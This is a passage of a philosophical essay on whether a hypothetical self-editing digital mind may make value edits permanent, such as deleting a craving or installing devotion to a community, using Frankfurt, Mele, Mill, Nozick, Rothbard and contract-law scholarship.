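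Of these writers, Sebo comes closest to objecting to the method itself. He says that the day self and the night self should not condition themselves always to have the same preferences, since they might have good reason to want to stay somewhat divided. They should instead live fairly with their differences. If Doug already exists, deleting his love of music to give the poet some peace is an attack on him. On this reasoning, the craving edit needs more defence than it first seemed to, at least for a mind torn between a part that wants the craving and a part that doesn't. If the mind would rather be without the craving even while it is craving, the two parts agree and neither is attacking the other. The devotion edit has no present victim of this kind, because the dissenter is someone the mind might have become later. Sebo's duties hold between selves who can affect each other, and the edit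 prevents that later self from existing.

Averaging the ratings of one's earlier and later selves makes things worse. Suppose a mind rates life with the devotion at 4 and life without it at 6. If it makes the edit, its later self will rate the devoted life at 10. If it doesn't, its later self will still rate the undevoted life at 6. With equal weights, the edit scores 7 and leaving things alone scores 6. The edit wins because it creates a later self that is certain to approve of it. Pettigrew could give that self less weight, and he does ask whether some selves deserve more than others, but he would need a reason that didn't also discount the views of a parent who comes to love an adopted child.

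On Radden's view, changing one's mind is an expression of autonomy, so a person who can no longer do it has lost some autonomy, even if they would never have changed their mind. She regards binding oneself as an expression of autonomy too, so this loss counts against permanent binding without ruling it out. In the edited Russian's case, the loss might never show. If the villages went hungry, he could see it as well as his wife could and might be just as sorry, but he could not wish to be a man who would let the hunger count against his ideals.

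## Whether losing the ability to want otherwise reduces freedom

The edited Russian can't wish to be rid of his socialism, and most people would probably say that this makes him less free. His defenders can point out that plenty of people could never bring themselves to betray a friend for money, and nobody thinks them less free than people who could. The strongest argument for the entrenched edit generalises from cases like that one:

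1. Being unable to will against what one most deeply values does not reduce one's freedom.
2. An edit can make a value that deep.
3. So an edit that makes a value that deep does not reduce one's freedom.

The conclusion follows only if "deep" means the same thing in both premises. Loyalty to a friend may be deep because it is so strong that no offer would make the person give it up. It may also be deep because it is her own, having developed alongside her other beliefs and attachments. An edit could presumably make a value as strong as anyone liked, but it is less clear that it could make the value the mind's own.

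### Necessity from outside and from within

In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt (2009) describes a popular ideal of freedom in which people should have as many alternatives as possible in designing their lives. If freedom were only a matter of having alternatives, the edited Russian would have less of it. Medieval critics of vows similarly argued that a good act is better the more freely someone does it, so it is foolish to bind oneself to doing good.

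Aquinas answers critics of vows in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, in a chapter called *Against those who find fault with Vows*. He says they misunderstand necessity. Being forced to act against one's will does make an act less praiseworthy, but necessity can also come from a person's own inclination. The more firmly someone has acquired a virtue, the more strongly it moves her and the less likely she is to stray. Perfect virtue makes acting well practically inevitable, as it does for the blessed in heaven, who cannot sin. Aquinas thinks the blessed lose no freedom by this and that their acts are no less good.

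In the Summa Theologiae, Aquinas says only that the necessity of a vow bears "a certain resemblance" to the condition of the blessed in heaven. He compares a nun who must fast to keep her vow to a traveller who must find a ship to cross the sea. She may still be bored with fasting. His defence of vows therefore doesn't cover an entrenched edit, which would remove both the boredom and any wish to stop.

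Aquinas's remark about the blessed looks more useful to someone defending the edit, but it concerns a will fixed on the good. In his theology the blessed see God directly, so they can't be mistaken about what is good and will never learn anything that ought to change their minds. He gives no such reassurance about a will fixed on something bad. A mind that permanently devotes itself to a community knows far less about that community than the blessed know about God.

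### Luther at Worms

In April 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms demanded that Martin Luther take back his writings. He refused, supposedly with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other." Forell (1988), in *Luther and Christian Liberty*, thinks Luther probably never said "Here I stand", but philosophers still quote the line because it describes a familiar experience. People who quote it don't think Luther was confessing a weakness. As *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes, his inability to do anything else seems to give the decision more weight.

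Frankfurt uses Luther as an example of volitional necessity, which means being unable to will an act because of what one cares about. Luther knew how to recant and was physically able to, but he couldn't bring himself to do it and didn't wish that he could.

Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that losing the ability to want otherwise does not reduce freedom. On his account, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and no other part of her opposes it. If she acts from envy while wishing she were generous, her will is not free. If she acts generously and wants to be moved by generosity, she has as much freedom as anyone can conceive of, even if she could not have had a different will.

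Frankfurt applies this to love, which for him includes devotion to a group, an ideal or a tradition. A lover can't help loving, and so can't help treating the good of what he loves as a strong reason to act. An addict may find her craving just as hard to resist, but she gives in unwillingly, while the lover fully endorses his love. The necessities of love, Frankfurt writes, "may be irresistible, but they are not coercive".

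He adds that a wholehearted lover cannot even try to stop loving. Some steps might make his love fade, but he can't bring himself to take them because no part of him has any interest in being free of it. This description nearly fits a mind after an entrenched edit.

Frankfurt's lover and a mind with an entrenched edit differ in how long they are unable to want otherwise. The lover can't want to stop loving now, but Frankfurt accepts that love comes and goes within a single life. People discover that what they love isn't what they thought it was, or that it conflicts with something they love more. He also admits that most people are too ambivalent to fit his description, and he assumes wholehearted lovers to keep the discussion simple. An entrenched edit would have to make the mind wholehearted and keep it wholehearted whatever it later discovered.

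### Objections to Frankfurt

Pettigrew mentions Marilyn Friedman's 1986 objection that when a person's desires conflict with her desires about them, it is unclear why the second-order desires should win. Suber's self-editing machine could end such a conflict by deleting either its craving or its wish to quit, and on Frankfurt's account its will would be equally free in both cases.

Frankfurt himself once held a stricter view. In a 1971 paper, he imagined a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction, and said that this man's will is not free because he would want the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it. By that standard, a devotion that would persist without the mind's approval would not be free either, even if the mind always approved of it.

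Gary Watson questions whether caring about something is enough for it to represent where a person stands. According to Perring's review of Watson's essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Watson distinguishes what people care about from what they value or endorse as a principle or goal, and both from motives that depend on neither. Caring and valuing can conflict. A man may care so much about his father's approval that he can't bring himself to change careers, yet think he would be better off caring less. He is unable to act against something he cares about deeply, but few people would compare his inability to Luther's inability to recant.

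Frankfurt replied that people don't always need to evaluate their desires. That seems right about a mother, who can love her child without first judging it valuable. His reply is less convincing for a mind deciding whether to make a desire permanent, because that decision requires evaluating the desire.

Susan Wolf's objection is probably the most serious. She imagines JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and becomes just like him. As an adult, JoJo does what he wants and is the man he wants to be, so his will has the harmony Frankfurt requires. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. On her view, responsibility requires the ability to understand what is good or bad about an action. Perring reports that Watson doesn't treat this as a rival to the view that people are responsible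 for acts that express who they really are, and that Watson thinks both ideas are central to ethical life.

Frankfurt thinks people need volitional necessities, or fixed limits on what they can care about, because without them their decisions would be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be autonomous. This might give a mind that could rewrite anything about itself a reason to make an entrenched edit, since it would have no limits until it made some. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that people can form autonomous cares while remaining able to form others. Its argument relies on a demanding view of free will, on which a person must have real alternatives. But the worry about arbitrariness seems weak even without that view, since plenty of people keep their friends for decades while still being able to give them up.

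Luther's case supports the first premise only because we assume he understood what he was refusing. If he had been unable to see any point in his opponents' arguments, his inability to recant would look more like JoJo's inability to feel pity. So the premise is plausible for people whose values leave their understanding intact, but doubtful for others.

### Ann, Beth and the psychologists

The second premise is that an edit can make a value as deep as the values that people grow into. Frankfurt says that people cannot have whatever will they want just by asking for it, and Marta Szabat quotes an earlier essay of his in which he says that a decision may show only what someone intends his will to be, not what it is. A man can decide to love his stepson and find a year later that he doesn't. A digital mind could avoid this difficulty by directly changing what it cares about, instead of only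 deciding to care. It remains unclear whether a value acquired this way belongs to the mind as Luther's belonged to him.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument against the autonomy of values that someone else installs. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, on reflection, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has psychologists secretly study Ann and give Beth the same values, erasing those that would compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on her life and approves of it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in valuing philosophy as she does but Beth is not, because the psychologists bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mind and left her with values she is practically unable to shed.

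Beth's present state of mind may be no different from Ann's, so the difference between them has to lie in how they came to be as they are. In 1991, John Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have inhibited it. Beth fails this test because she would have objected if she had known about the dean's plan.

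Frankfurt rejects conditions like these. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they partly produced them through the habits they chose to form. Frankfurt replies that people become responsible for a character by identifying with it, however they came to have it. He allows that a person's will might become free through causes outside her control, or even by chance. It seems to follow that Beth is as free as Ann.

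A defender of the entrenched edit can reply to Mele that the mind knowingly installed the value itself. Mele agrees that this matters, since his account makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. If Beth had wanted to work harder and had hired the psychologists, her new values would have a much better claim to be hers. A mind that thinks carefully about a value edit before making it also passes Christman's test, because it attended to how the desire would develop and did not resist.

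I'd be tempted to call this a complete answer to the Beth case, if it did not undermine the first half of the argument. 

The reply works only if a value's history matters, and Frankfurt defends the first premise by denying that it does. Someone could reasonably hold that freedom requires both a harmonious will and an acceptable history. But then the mind's freedom depends on how well it made the original decision, and its later wholeheartedness cannot make up for a bad one.

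Suppose Beth hires the psychologists because the dean has threatened to end her contract. She arranged the treatment herself, but the threat seems to have inhibited her reflection. A community that requires devotion for membership would put a digital mind in a similar position.

A gradual edit can also weaken a mind's ability to object to later steps. Suppose a mind installs its devotion in ten small steps and reconsiders after each. By the seventh step it may already be too devoted to object to the eighth, so its lack of resistance is weak evidence that the edit is legitimate. Only its judgement before the first step is clearly independent of the edit, and that judgement would have to cover all ten steps.

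Perhaps a value can also become a person's own after it arrives. Scanlon suggests that desires may be truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, not because we freely adopted them. After twenty years the devoted mind will have friends in the community, and memories and projects that would make little sense without its devotion. These ties make the devotion more its own. But Beth would have similar ties after twenty years of philosophy, so they can't be all that makes a value autonomous.

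Frankfurt thinks that nobody can work out what to care about without already caring about something. So a mind that installs a devotion to a community must do it for the sake of an existing concern, such as wanting to be less lonely or admiring the community's work with refugees. If that concern survives the edit, the mind can still ask whether it is less lonely or whether the community still helps refugees. The craving edit does well here, because the mind deletes the craving for the sake of its health and friendships and still cares about both afterwards. But an installed devotion may grow so important that the mind no longer minds if the refugees go without help, and then it has lost its original reason for the devotion.

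### Approval that the edit produces

Governments and companies sometimes try to influence people's choices without removing any options, for example by putting the healthiest dish first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called such measures nudges and proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". On one version of this test, a nudge is acceptable if the person it influenced is happy with both the influence and the decision after learning how the nudge worked.

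L. A. Paul and Sunstein point out that the test fails when the choice changes the person judging it, and Pettigrew illustrates this with an extreme version of his adoption case. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on a person firmly opposed to adopting a child until they agree to adopt one. Over the following months they come to love the child more than anything else. When they learn what the government did, they say they are glad, because otherwise they would not have this child. The government passes the test, though it plainly did not respect their autonomy.

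The parent, like Ahab, might not have been grateful, whereas an entrenched edit makes approval certain. A calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that a mind is 70 per cent confident that an edit would serve its considered values. If the edit is an ordinary one, the mind might expect to approve afterwards with a probability of 90 per cent if the edit is good and 30 per cent if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, approval should then raise its confidence to

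(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875.

If the edit guarantees approval, both probabilities are 100 per cent, and the same calculation gives 0.7, the probability the mind started with. Its approval is therefore no evidence, however warm or articulate it is.

On many accounts of autonomy, a person's endorsement of a value is what makes the value her own, so someone might say that endorsement was never supposed to be evidence. Pettigrew asks when the endorsement has to happen. If endorsing a value while having it is enough, an addict may count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If the endorsement has to come earlier, people who come to love a child they didn't want won't be autonomous as parents, which seems harsh.

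In the two edits, unlike the adoption case, the mind endorses the change beforehand. That endorsement is better evidence, because the edit did not produce it and the mind could have refused. It may also still count after the edit. *Against those who find fault with Vows* compares a vow to a journey undertaken for God's sake. The traveller doesn't have to think of God at every step, because his original intention persists throughout. In the same way, a considered decision to become devoted might give the later devotion some of its authority. But a traveller who hears that the road ahead has flooded can still judge whether to go on, whereas a mind whose edit had gone too deep could not reconsider its devotion.

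An earlier self's endorsement is also only as good as its understanding of the change. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul contrasts ordinary precommitment with transformative choices. Someone who bans ice cream from the house knows what ice cream is like and what it does to her, but someone considering becoming religious after a life of scepticism doesn't know what that will be like, and it may change even her highest-order preferences. The mind making the craving edit resembles the person who bans ice cream, since it knows the craving and probably remembers some hours without it. The mind making the devotion edit may have lived in the community for years without ever being devoted, so it endorses a state it knows only from other people's descriptions.

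Paul also gives a reason for some kinds of closed-mindedness. Considering certain evidence properly might require a person to change so much that, by her present standards, the change would corrupt her judgement. She might reasonably refuse to consider it, as a kind of precommitment. A mind that feared skilful manipulators could likewise defend an entrenched edit as a way to protect its present judgement. This defence is weaker for an edit that changes how the mind weighs evidence about its community. If the mind wants to preserve its present way of weighing evidence, such an edit does the damage it was meant to prevent.

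### Whether there is a right to stay the same

Fixing the values one already has looks easier to defend than installing new ones. Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people have a right to make transformative choices and so discover who they will become. Silver (2026) builds on this in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, arguing that people also have a moral right to choose not to have transformative experiences, and so affirm who they have been.

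Silver adapts an example from the film *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor learns that her future son will lead humanity in a war against machines. Suppose a visitor from the future demands that she become pregnant for humanity's sake. Silver thinks perhaps she ought to have the child, but the visitor would still wrong her by demanding it. In another case, Samuel is seventeen and could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Even if that would make him happier, Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to do it.

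The right rests on self-authorship. Adults have partly made themselves through their earlier autonomous choices, and Silver, citing Christman and Mele, thinks this history is necessary for having values of one's own rather than being moved by urges. People don't need to have lived well to have the right, but they can forfeit it by wronging others, as criminals and bullies do.

A mind's right to refuse each change as it comes does not clearly extend to refusing them all at once. On Silver's account, people exercise the right by deciding, when they have a choice, to stay as they are, whereas a mind that has permanently fixed its values stays as it is without deciding. Silver also keeps Akhlaghi's right to change, and suspects that the two may be parts of one more general right. If so, a mind that fixed its values permanently would be using one part of that right to end the other. Nor does Silver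 think that self-respect forbids change. He thinks that changing capriciously disrespects one's earlier choices, but accepts that people may have good reasons to change.

Silver's right more clearly supports a mind that refuses the devotion edit, since the edit would transform it. If the community insisted, the mind could say it was entitled to stay as it was, even if devotion would make it happier.

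He also accepts an awkward consequence of his view. People who have only just become autonomous have little autonomous history to affirm, so their claim not to change is weaker. This matters for a digital mind in its first weeks. If it permanently fixed the values its makers chose, it would mostly be preserving their decisions.

### Wanting to go back and having reasons to

A mind could become unable to want reversion in two ways, not distinguished so far in this report. It might be unable to want its old values back but still understand and weigh the reasons for restoring them. Or it might be unable to weigh those reasons, so that an argument for reversion would seem to it meaningless or an insult to the community.

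On Frankfurt's account, someone can lose the ability to want otherwise without losing the ability to judge that acting otherwise would be right. A person may judge that an act is appropriate, or even required, and still find that he can't go through with it. A man might conclude that his old dog is suffering and should be put down, and then be unable to hand over the lead at the vet's. Similarly, a devoted mind might conclude from its community's conduct that the case for reversion was strong, and tell a friend so, while having no desire to revert.

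The argument can defend no more than that. Its first premise was plausible for someone like Luther, who understood what he was refusing, but Wolf's objection applies directly to a mind that can't understand what it is refusing. Frankfurt's account of how love can go wrong supports the same conclusion. People need to learn more about what they love because it may differ from what they supposed, and a mind that cannot weigh what it learns cannot correct the mistake. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* makes a related point about integrity, that someone can be committed to the right things in the wrong way.

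Frankfurt would object that it isn't always good to keep weighing reasons. David Hume remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt replies that a rational person finds some options unthinkable, and that someone who decided against destroying the world only after careful thought would already have something wrong with him. But Frankfurt is describing limits that he thinks nearly all human beings share, such as not wanting misery for its own sake. He treats devotion to a particular group as a personal matter that depends on experience and may change with it. A mind that reasonably refuses to reconsider torture has no comparable reason to refuse to reconsider its membership of a community.

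Even the milder loss can reduce freedom. While the reasons favour the edit, a mind that can't want to reverse it is missing no ability it would use. But if the reasons come to favour going back, the mind can see that it should and still can't want to. It is then less free than someone who can act on her own judgement and, like the man at the vet's, would need somebody else to act for it.

It may also be hard to remove the wish to revert without affecting judgement. This seems possible for the craving edit, because a mind can assess the arguments for drinking without any taste for drink. It is harder for devotion because, on Frankfurt's account, loving something partly consists in treating its interests as especially strong reasons, so installing a love always changes how a mind weighs things. A parent weighs reasons this way too, and can still take in the news that her son has hurt someone.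 An edit that left the mind as open to bad news about what it loves as a parent is would be much easier to defend than one that left it unable to understand such news.

Luther's reported speech at Worms fits the milder case. He said he would not recant unless Scripture or plain reason convinced him, so he at least claimed to be open to argument. He had been just as serious some fifteen years earlier, when he took lifelong vows as a friar. He later came to think such vows were a mistake, and in 1525 he married a former nun. If at twenty-two he had been able to make his devotion to his order permanent, and to lose the ability to weigh arguments against it, he would probably never have written the works he was asked to recant.

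## Whether freedom includes the freedom to give it up

A young friar who made his devotion permanent would be using his freedom to give some of it up. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about a cruder case, in which someone agrees to become another person's slave.

### Mill on selling oneself

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that people should generally keep agreements that concern only themselves, but he notes that in his own country and most others a contract to become a slave is void. He argues that we let people run their own affairs out of regard for their liberty, and also because they seldom choose what they can't bear and usually pursue their own good better than others would. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Because he cannot leave afterwards, his staying is no sign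 that his position suits him. Mill concludes that liberty cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free".

Mill's passage on selling oneself into slavery contains two arguments, one about the purpose of respecting choices and one about evidence. The argument about purpose is more famous but weaker. If we respect people's choices so that they will have as much freedom as possible over their lives, a man who sells himself does defeat that purpose. But so does a patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, since death ends every later choice, and most people think a competent adult may refuse. We may instead respect people's choices because their lives are their own to direct. Mill seems to believe this too, since he says earlier in *On Liberty* that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. On that view, a man who sells himself to pay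 for his daughter's operation is directing his life, and Mill needs another reason to stop him.

Plenty of ordinary choices close off later ones as well. Someone who spends twelve years training as a surgeon is unlikely to become a concert pianist, and a man who has a vasectomy may never father a child. Mill admits that his reasons apply far beyond slavery. He replies that life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but never to give it up altogether. The distinction is sensible, but he doesn't say when accepting limits amounts to giving freedom up. He also doubts that any agreement, except one about money or its equivalent, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw.

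Mill's argument about evidence is sounder. If an employee who could leave tomorrow stays, the job is probably tolerable, but a slave's staying shows nothing. After an entrenched edit, the fact that a mind keeps its new values is no better evidence that it is well off than its approval of them, so Mill's argument applies even to a contented mind that nobody owns. The argument removes a reason to think the mind is well off, but it doesn't show that the mind is badly off.

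### Nozick's permission and Feinberg's doubt

Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. He says little in support, but this fits his general view that individuals may waive their rights. He adds that a free system would also let a person commit himself permanently never to make such a deal. A self-editing mind could do this by making itself unable to want to be a slave. That edit would also be entrenched, and it would protect the mind's later choices. Anyone who objects to permanence as such has to object to this edit as well.

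Nozick's answer assumes that the seller chooses freely. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Joel Feinberg accepts that someone could voluntarily become a slave, but thinks the state may still refuse to recognise the contract. People who offer to sell themselves are quite likely to be desperate, deceived or ill. Checking whether each of them chose freely would be expensive and unreliable, and a mistake would leave someone enslaved for life. So the state may treat every such contract as involuntary, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

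The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose a proportion *p* of the people who sign are acting voluntarily, and refusing to enforce the contract costs each of them *B*. Enforcing it costs each of the others *H*. Refusing everyone is better on average when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pB*.

If 90 per cent of them are acting voluntarily, this holds whenever *H* is more than nine times *B*. Slavery contracts easily meet the condition. A man who truly wants to serve a master can go on serving without a court's help, so he loses only the higher price a buyer would pay for certainty. Someone wrongly held to the contract loses decades of his life.

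Feinberg's argument depends on how hard it is to verify that a choice is voluntary. Verification could become easier for a digital mind if engineers could keep a full record of its deliberation and learn to read it. That would weaken the case for refusing such a choice, though some minds would still voluntarily make bad choices.

### A will that nobody can hand over

Other libertarians reject slavery contracts because they think the seller has nothing to sell. The economist Murray Rothbard makes this argument in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, republished in Mises Daily as *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*. He thinks courts should enforce a contract only if breaking it amounts to keeping someone else's property. In his view, people can transfer a house or a car, but they keep control of their own minds and bodies whatever they sign.

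In Rothbard's example, Smith agrees to obey the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life. Rothbard thinks Smith may obey for as long as he likes, but if he leaves, no court should send him back or make him compensate the company for its disappointed expectations. If the company paid him a million dollars in advance, however, he must return it with interest, because money is transferable. *Inalienable Rights* argues similarly that people cannot in fact transfer responsibility for their actions, so a contract to do so is invalid.

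The law professor Randy Barnett (1986) also argues, in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights*, that a slave cannot have given his master complete control over his actions, because he would still have a duty to refuse an order to injure a bystander.

One difficulty with Rothbard's argument that nobody can transfer his will is that masters have never needed a slave's will. Slaves have always had wills of their own, and their masters used force on them anyway. Someone selling himself into slavery would have to give up his right not to be beaten or dragged back, and people do waive rights of that kind, as boxers do. Rothbard could reply that a boxer can stop the fight. That is a good reply, but it bases the objection to slavery on the claim that consent must be revocable, rather than on the claim that a will can't be transferred.

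Rothbard's rule also protects Smith less than it seems. Rothbard allows people to sign a bond promising to pay a penalty if they fail to perform. Smith could sign one with a penalty larger than everything he will ever earn. He would still be free to quit, but quitting would leave him in debt for life.

Self-editing creates a further problem, which Barnett anticipated. He concedes that his argument from impossibility doesn't cover commitments made possible by mind-altering drugs, brainwashing or psychosurgery, examples the philosopher Arthur Kuflik had raised. He also remarks, in a note about animals, that a buyer gets no more control than the seller had. Nobody can sell a horse that will cuddle up in bed unless they own such a horse. Human beings can't sell a permanently obedient self for the same reason, but a mind that can edit its own values could make itself permanently obedient and then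 sell itself.

The claim that a will cannot be transferred describes human limitations, which a digital mind might not share. Barnett's point about bystanders still applies, because a devoted mind would owe duties to people outside its community. Those duties limit what the mind may do for the community, but they don't settle whether it may become devoted in the first place.

### The power to revise a life

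Legal scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller offer another reason for refusing to enforce these contracts. In *Specific Performance*, they ask why courts in common-law countries such as the United States usually order people who break contracts to pay compensation rather than to do what they promised. They answer that contracts help people plan by letting them commit their future selves, but that people also have a right to rewrite the story of their lives. Paying compensation costs a person money but leaves her free to spend her days differently. An order to perform controls what she does, and it is most intrusive when she promised to work for someone, so courts don't order employees back to their jobs. Dagan and Heller argue that some commitments, such as indentured servitude, should be unenforceable even if technology gave people perfect foresight. They regard the present and future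 selves as one person, so they don't need Parfit's claim that the young Russian has ceased to exist.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks people should stick to their plans by default but give them up when they see conclusive reasons to change. A monk who keeps his vow through a dull winter can meet this standard, but a mind that can no longer weigh reasons against its devotion cannot, because it could not recognize anything it learned as a conclusive reason to change.

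However, Dagan and Heller are explaining when the state may use force, and nobody has to force a mind to stay if it never wants to leave. Anyone who objects to the edit itself has to explain why the ability to change matters to someone who will never want to use it.

Aditi Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that the power to revise a commitment is valuable even when nothing outside the person has changed. She thinks that people keep working out what to value, and that someone who merely carried out values settled years ago would be a vessel for a former self. People also reason imperfectly from limited information, so their values are probably wrong somewhere, much as any single measurement of a table is slightly off. Someone who refuses ever to reconsider them gives up trying to get them right.

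Bagchi accepts that an agent with perfect reasoning and complete information could settle its values for good. A digital mind might reason better than people do, but it would still not know how its community will behave in thirty years. Bagchi also thinks people can reasonably disagree about how much to change. Some are proud of their constancy and others of reinventing themselves, and a liberal state should not decide between them. A mind that prized constancy could use this to defend making one desire permanent. Fixing everything it cares about would be harder to defend, because that leaves no room for the revision that Bagchi thinks agency requires.

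Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, doubts that a later choice deserves any special respect. He discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case decided in 2000. A married couple froze embryos for fertility treatment, and the wife wrote on the clinic's consent forms, which her husband signed, that she should have the embryos if they separated. After they had twins and later divorced, she asked for the remaining embryos. The court refused, adding that it would not have enforced even an unambiguous agreement that made someone a parent against their will.

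Matsumura asks why the husband's later wish not to become a father again should count for more than his earlier promise, since both concerned parenthood. He also warns that if later choices always win, people will be unable to make some plans because nobody can rely on them. This is a fair criticism of any rule that prefers a choice only because it came later. No outcome in this case could have kept everyone's options open, because using the embryos could have made the man a father again for good, and destroying them would have ended the woman's chance to have those children.

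One can agree with Matsumura that the husband should have kept his word and still think Bagchi is right. Enforcing the promise would have decided what happened to four embryos, but the husband could still have resented the decision, regretted signing, and worked out what kind of father to be. Editing himself so that he could never object to anything his wife decided would have taken much more from him than his say over the embryos.

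### Using up one choice, or ending choice

The distinction between those two losses clarifies Mill's contrast between limiting freedom and resigning it. Some bindings limit freedom by permanently closing certain options, but the person can still set other aims and decide how to live with the result, even if it was a mistake. A man who regrets his vasectomy can adopt a child, or decide that he is happier as an uncle. A person resigns freedom when a binding puts nearly all their later decisions under someone else's control or under a purpose they can't reconsider. A slave may choose which row to hoe first, but the master decides what the work is for, where the slave lives and whom he sees.

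Many cases fall in between, and both the length and the breadth of a binding matter. Ten years of indentured labour is worse than one, and an indenture that also forbids marriage is worse than one that covers only working hours. Counting the options that remain is a poor way to judge a binding, because a prisoner with two hundred television channels has many options but little control over his life.

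The patient who refuses a transfusion is a counterexample if the rule is that nobody may ever end their own ability to choose, but that patient will not have to live with the decision. Barnett suggests that someone who submits to a procedure that makes them permanently dependent may be committing "a nonfatal kind of 'suicide'". The comparison supports Nozick, because people who may refuse to go on living might seem entitled to give up less than life. But the survivor has years ahead that may go badly and can no longer do anything about it, which is a reason to treat the nonfatal case more strictly.

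On this test, the craving edit removes only one line of choice, since it leaves most of the mind's judgement alone. If evenings with its old drinking companions become dull, the mind can look for other company. But several such edits could add up. A mind that deleted fifty desires one at a time, each for a decent reason, might have little left to choose between. So anyone judging the fiftieth edit should take the first forty-nine into account.

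The devotion edit is harder to classify. The devoted mind takes no orders and can use its own judgement about how to help the community. It may also choose freely in matters that don't affect the community, such as what music to listen to. But the devotion ranks above most of its other concerns, so it determines the purpose of most large decisions, and the mind is poorly placed to reconsider it. The edit is therefore much closer to ending choice than to closing off one area of it. If the devotion included deference to the community's leaders, the mind would be much like a slave who obeyed without an overseer.

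### When a binding needs no court

A society can disapprove of slavery contracts without banning them. A person may agree to serve a corporation until he dies, but if he leaves, the courts won't force him back. Revolutionary France at first treated religious vows similarly. The state can also refuse to enforce a promise without condemning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) cites Joseph Raz's argument that a state which enforces promises for their own sake is enforcing morality, which he thinks is not a proper aim of contract law.

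Refusing to enforce slavery contracts also restores Mill's evidence, since a servant who could leave any morning and doesn't is probably content enough. *Slavery Contracts and Inalienable Rights* (2013) argues that the law should not even permit such contracts. For human beings, the difference between banning them and refusing to enforce them may not matter much in practice. If no court will return a runaway and the police will stop anyone who tries to, a slavery contract is little more than a job the servant can quit.

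Courts don't need to enforce an entrenched edit, because the mind will never try to leave. But they can still protect the mind beforehand by refusing to enforce its promises. Suppose it has promised its community that it will become devoted, then decides against it the night before. On Barnett's view, nobody may hold it to the promise, because it cannot give away its right to decide whether to undergo such a procedure. But if it goes ahead voluntarily, he thinks other people might have no right to stop it by force. He compares such intervention to kidnapping members of religious cults to "deprogramme" them, which he regards as rightly controversial. He suggests that a master whose servant had become dependent through such a procedure would be legally responsible for the servant as a guardian. That might protect a helpless servant, but a court seems unlikely to appoint a guardian for a devoted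 mind that is articulate, competent and happy.

Society therefore has to decide before the edit whether to permit, forbid or regulate it. This changes the result of Feinberg's argument. A willing slave loses little when courts refuse to enforce his contract, because he can serve anyway, whereas a willing mind that is forbidden an edit loses everything it hoped to gain from it. Wrongly allowing an edit may also do more harm than wrongly allowing a contract that no court will enforce, because the victim of the edit won't run away.

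Some invented figures show how the two edits could call for different policies. Suppose again that 90 per cent of the minds asking for an edit do so voluntarily, and that each of them would gain 10 units of benefit. If the craving edit would harm each of the others by 30 units, permitting it gives an average gain of 9 − 3 = 6 for each mind that asks, so a ban would be a mistake. If the devotion edit would harm each of the others by 200 units, permitting it gives 9 − 20 = −11, and a ban is better. But if a check, perhaps an interview after a waiting period, could catch two thirds of the involuntary cases without turning away anyone else, the average for the devotion edit would be about 9 − 6.7 = 2.3. Regulation would then be better than either a ban or free permission, as long as the burden of the check was less than that gain. The calculation leaves out minds that choose voluntarily and whose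 community later turns cruel, and those might be the worst cases.

A state also has to decide whom to regulate. In the same chapter, Mill opposes taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to buy, because how people spend their money is their own business. But he thinks sellers' interest in encouraging people to drink too much justifies restricting them. Applied to value edits, his view would leave a mind free to delete its craving but place duties on anyone who benefits from an edit, such as a company that sells edits or a community that recruits members through them. A community might have to show that a new member could refuse the edit without losing its home or income. These rules would not apply to a mind that edits itself in private without anyone's encouragement.

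## A digital mind that removes its own wish to change back

Rules for sellers and communities would not cover a mind that edits itself in private, so that mind has to decide for itself how much to make permanent. Making an edit permanent, such as one that removes a craving, involves several choices, and the mind could make some of them and decline the others. This assumes the mind has the standing to make decisions about itself, and people dispute whether any current AI system does.

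### Four choices in one edit

In the craving edit, the mind can change the value itself by deleting the craving. It can also change its second-order desire so that it never again wants to have the craving, and give up its disposition to accept restoration. Finally, it can destroy its stored pre-edit version or hand it over to someone else.

A mind can accept restoration without wanting it. A man who thinks his hearing is fine may still have it tested because his wife asks him to. Similarly, a mind with no wish to regain its old craving might agree to take it back if a friend it trusted showed that the edit had done some damage. The table adds the choices one at a time.

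| What the mind has given up | Can it want to change back? | Might it agree if a friend proposed it? | Could anyone still do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also the ability to want the old value back | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also the disposition to accept restoration | No | No | Only against its will |
| Also the stored earlier version | No | No | Probably not |

The edit counts as entrenched from the second row down, but the four rows leave the mind in very different positions.

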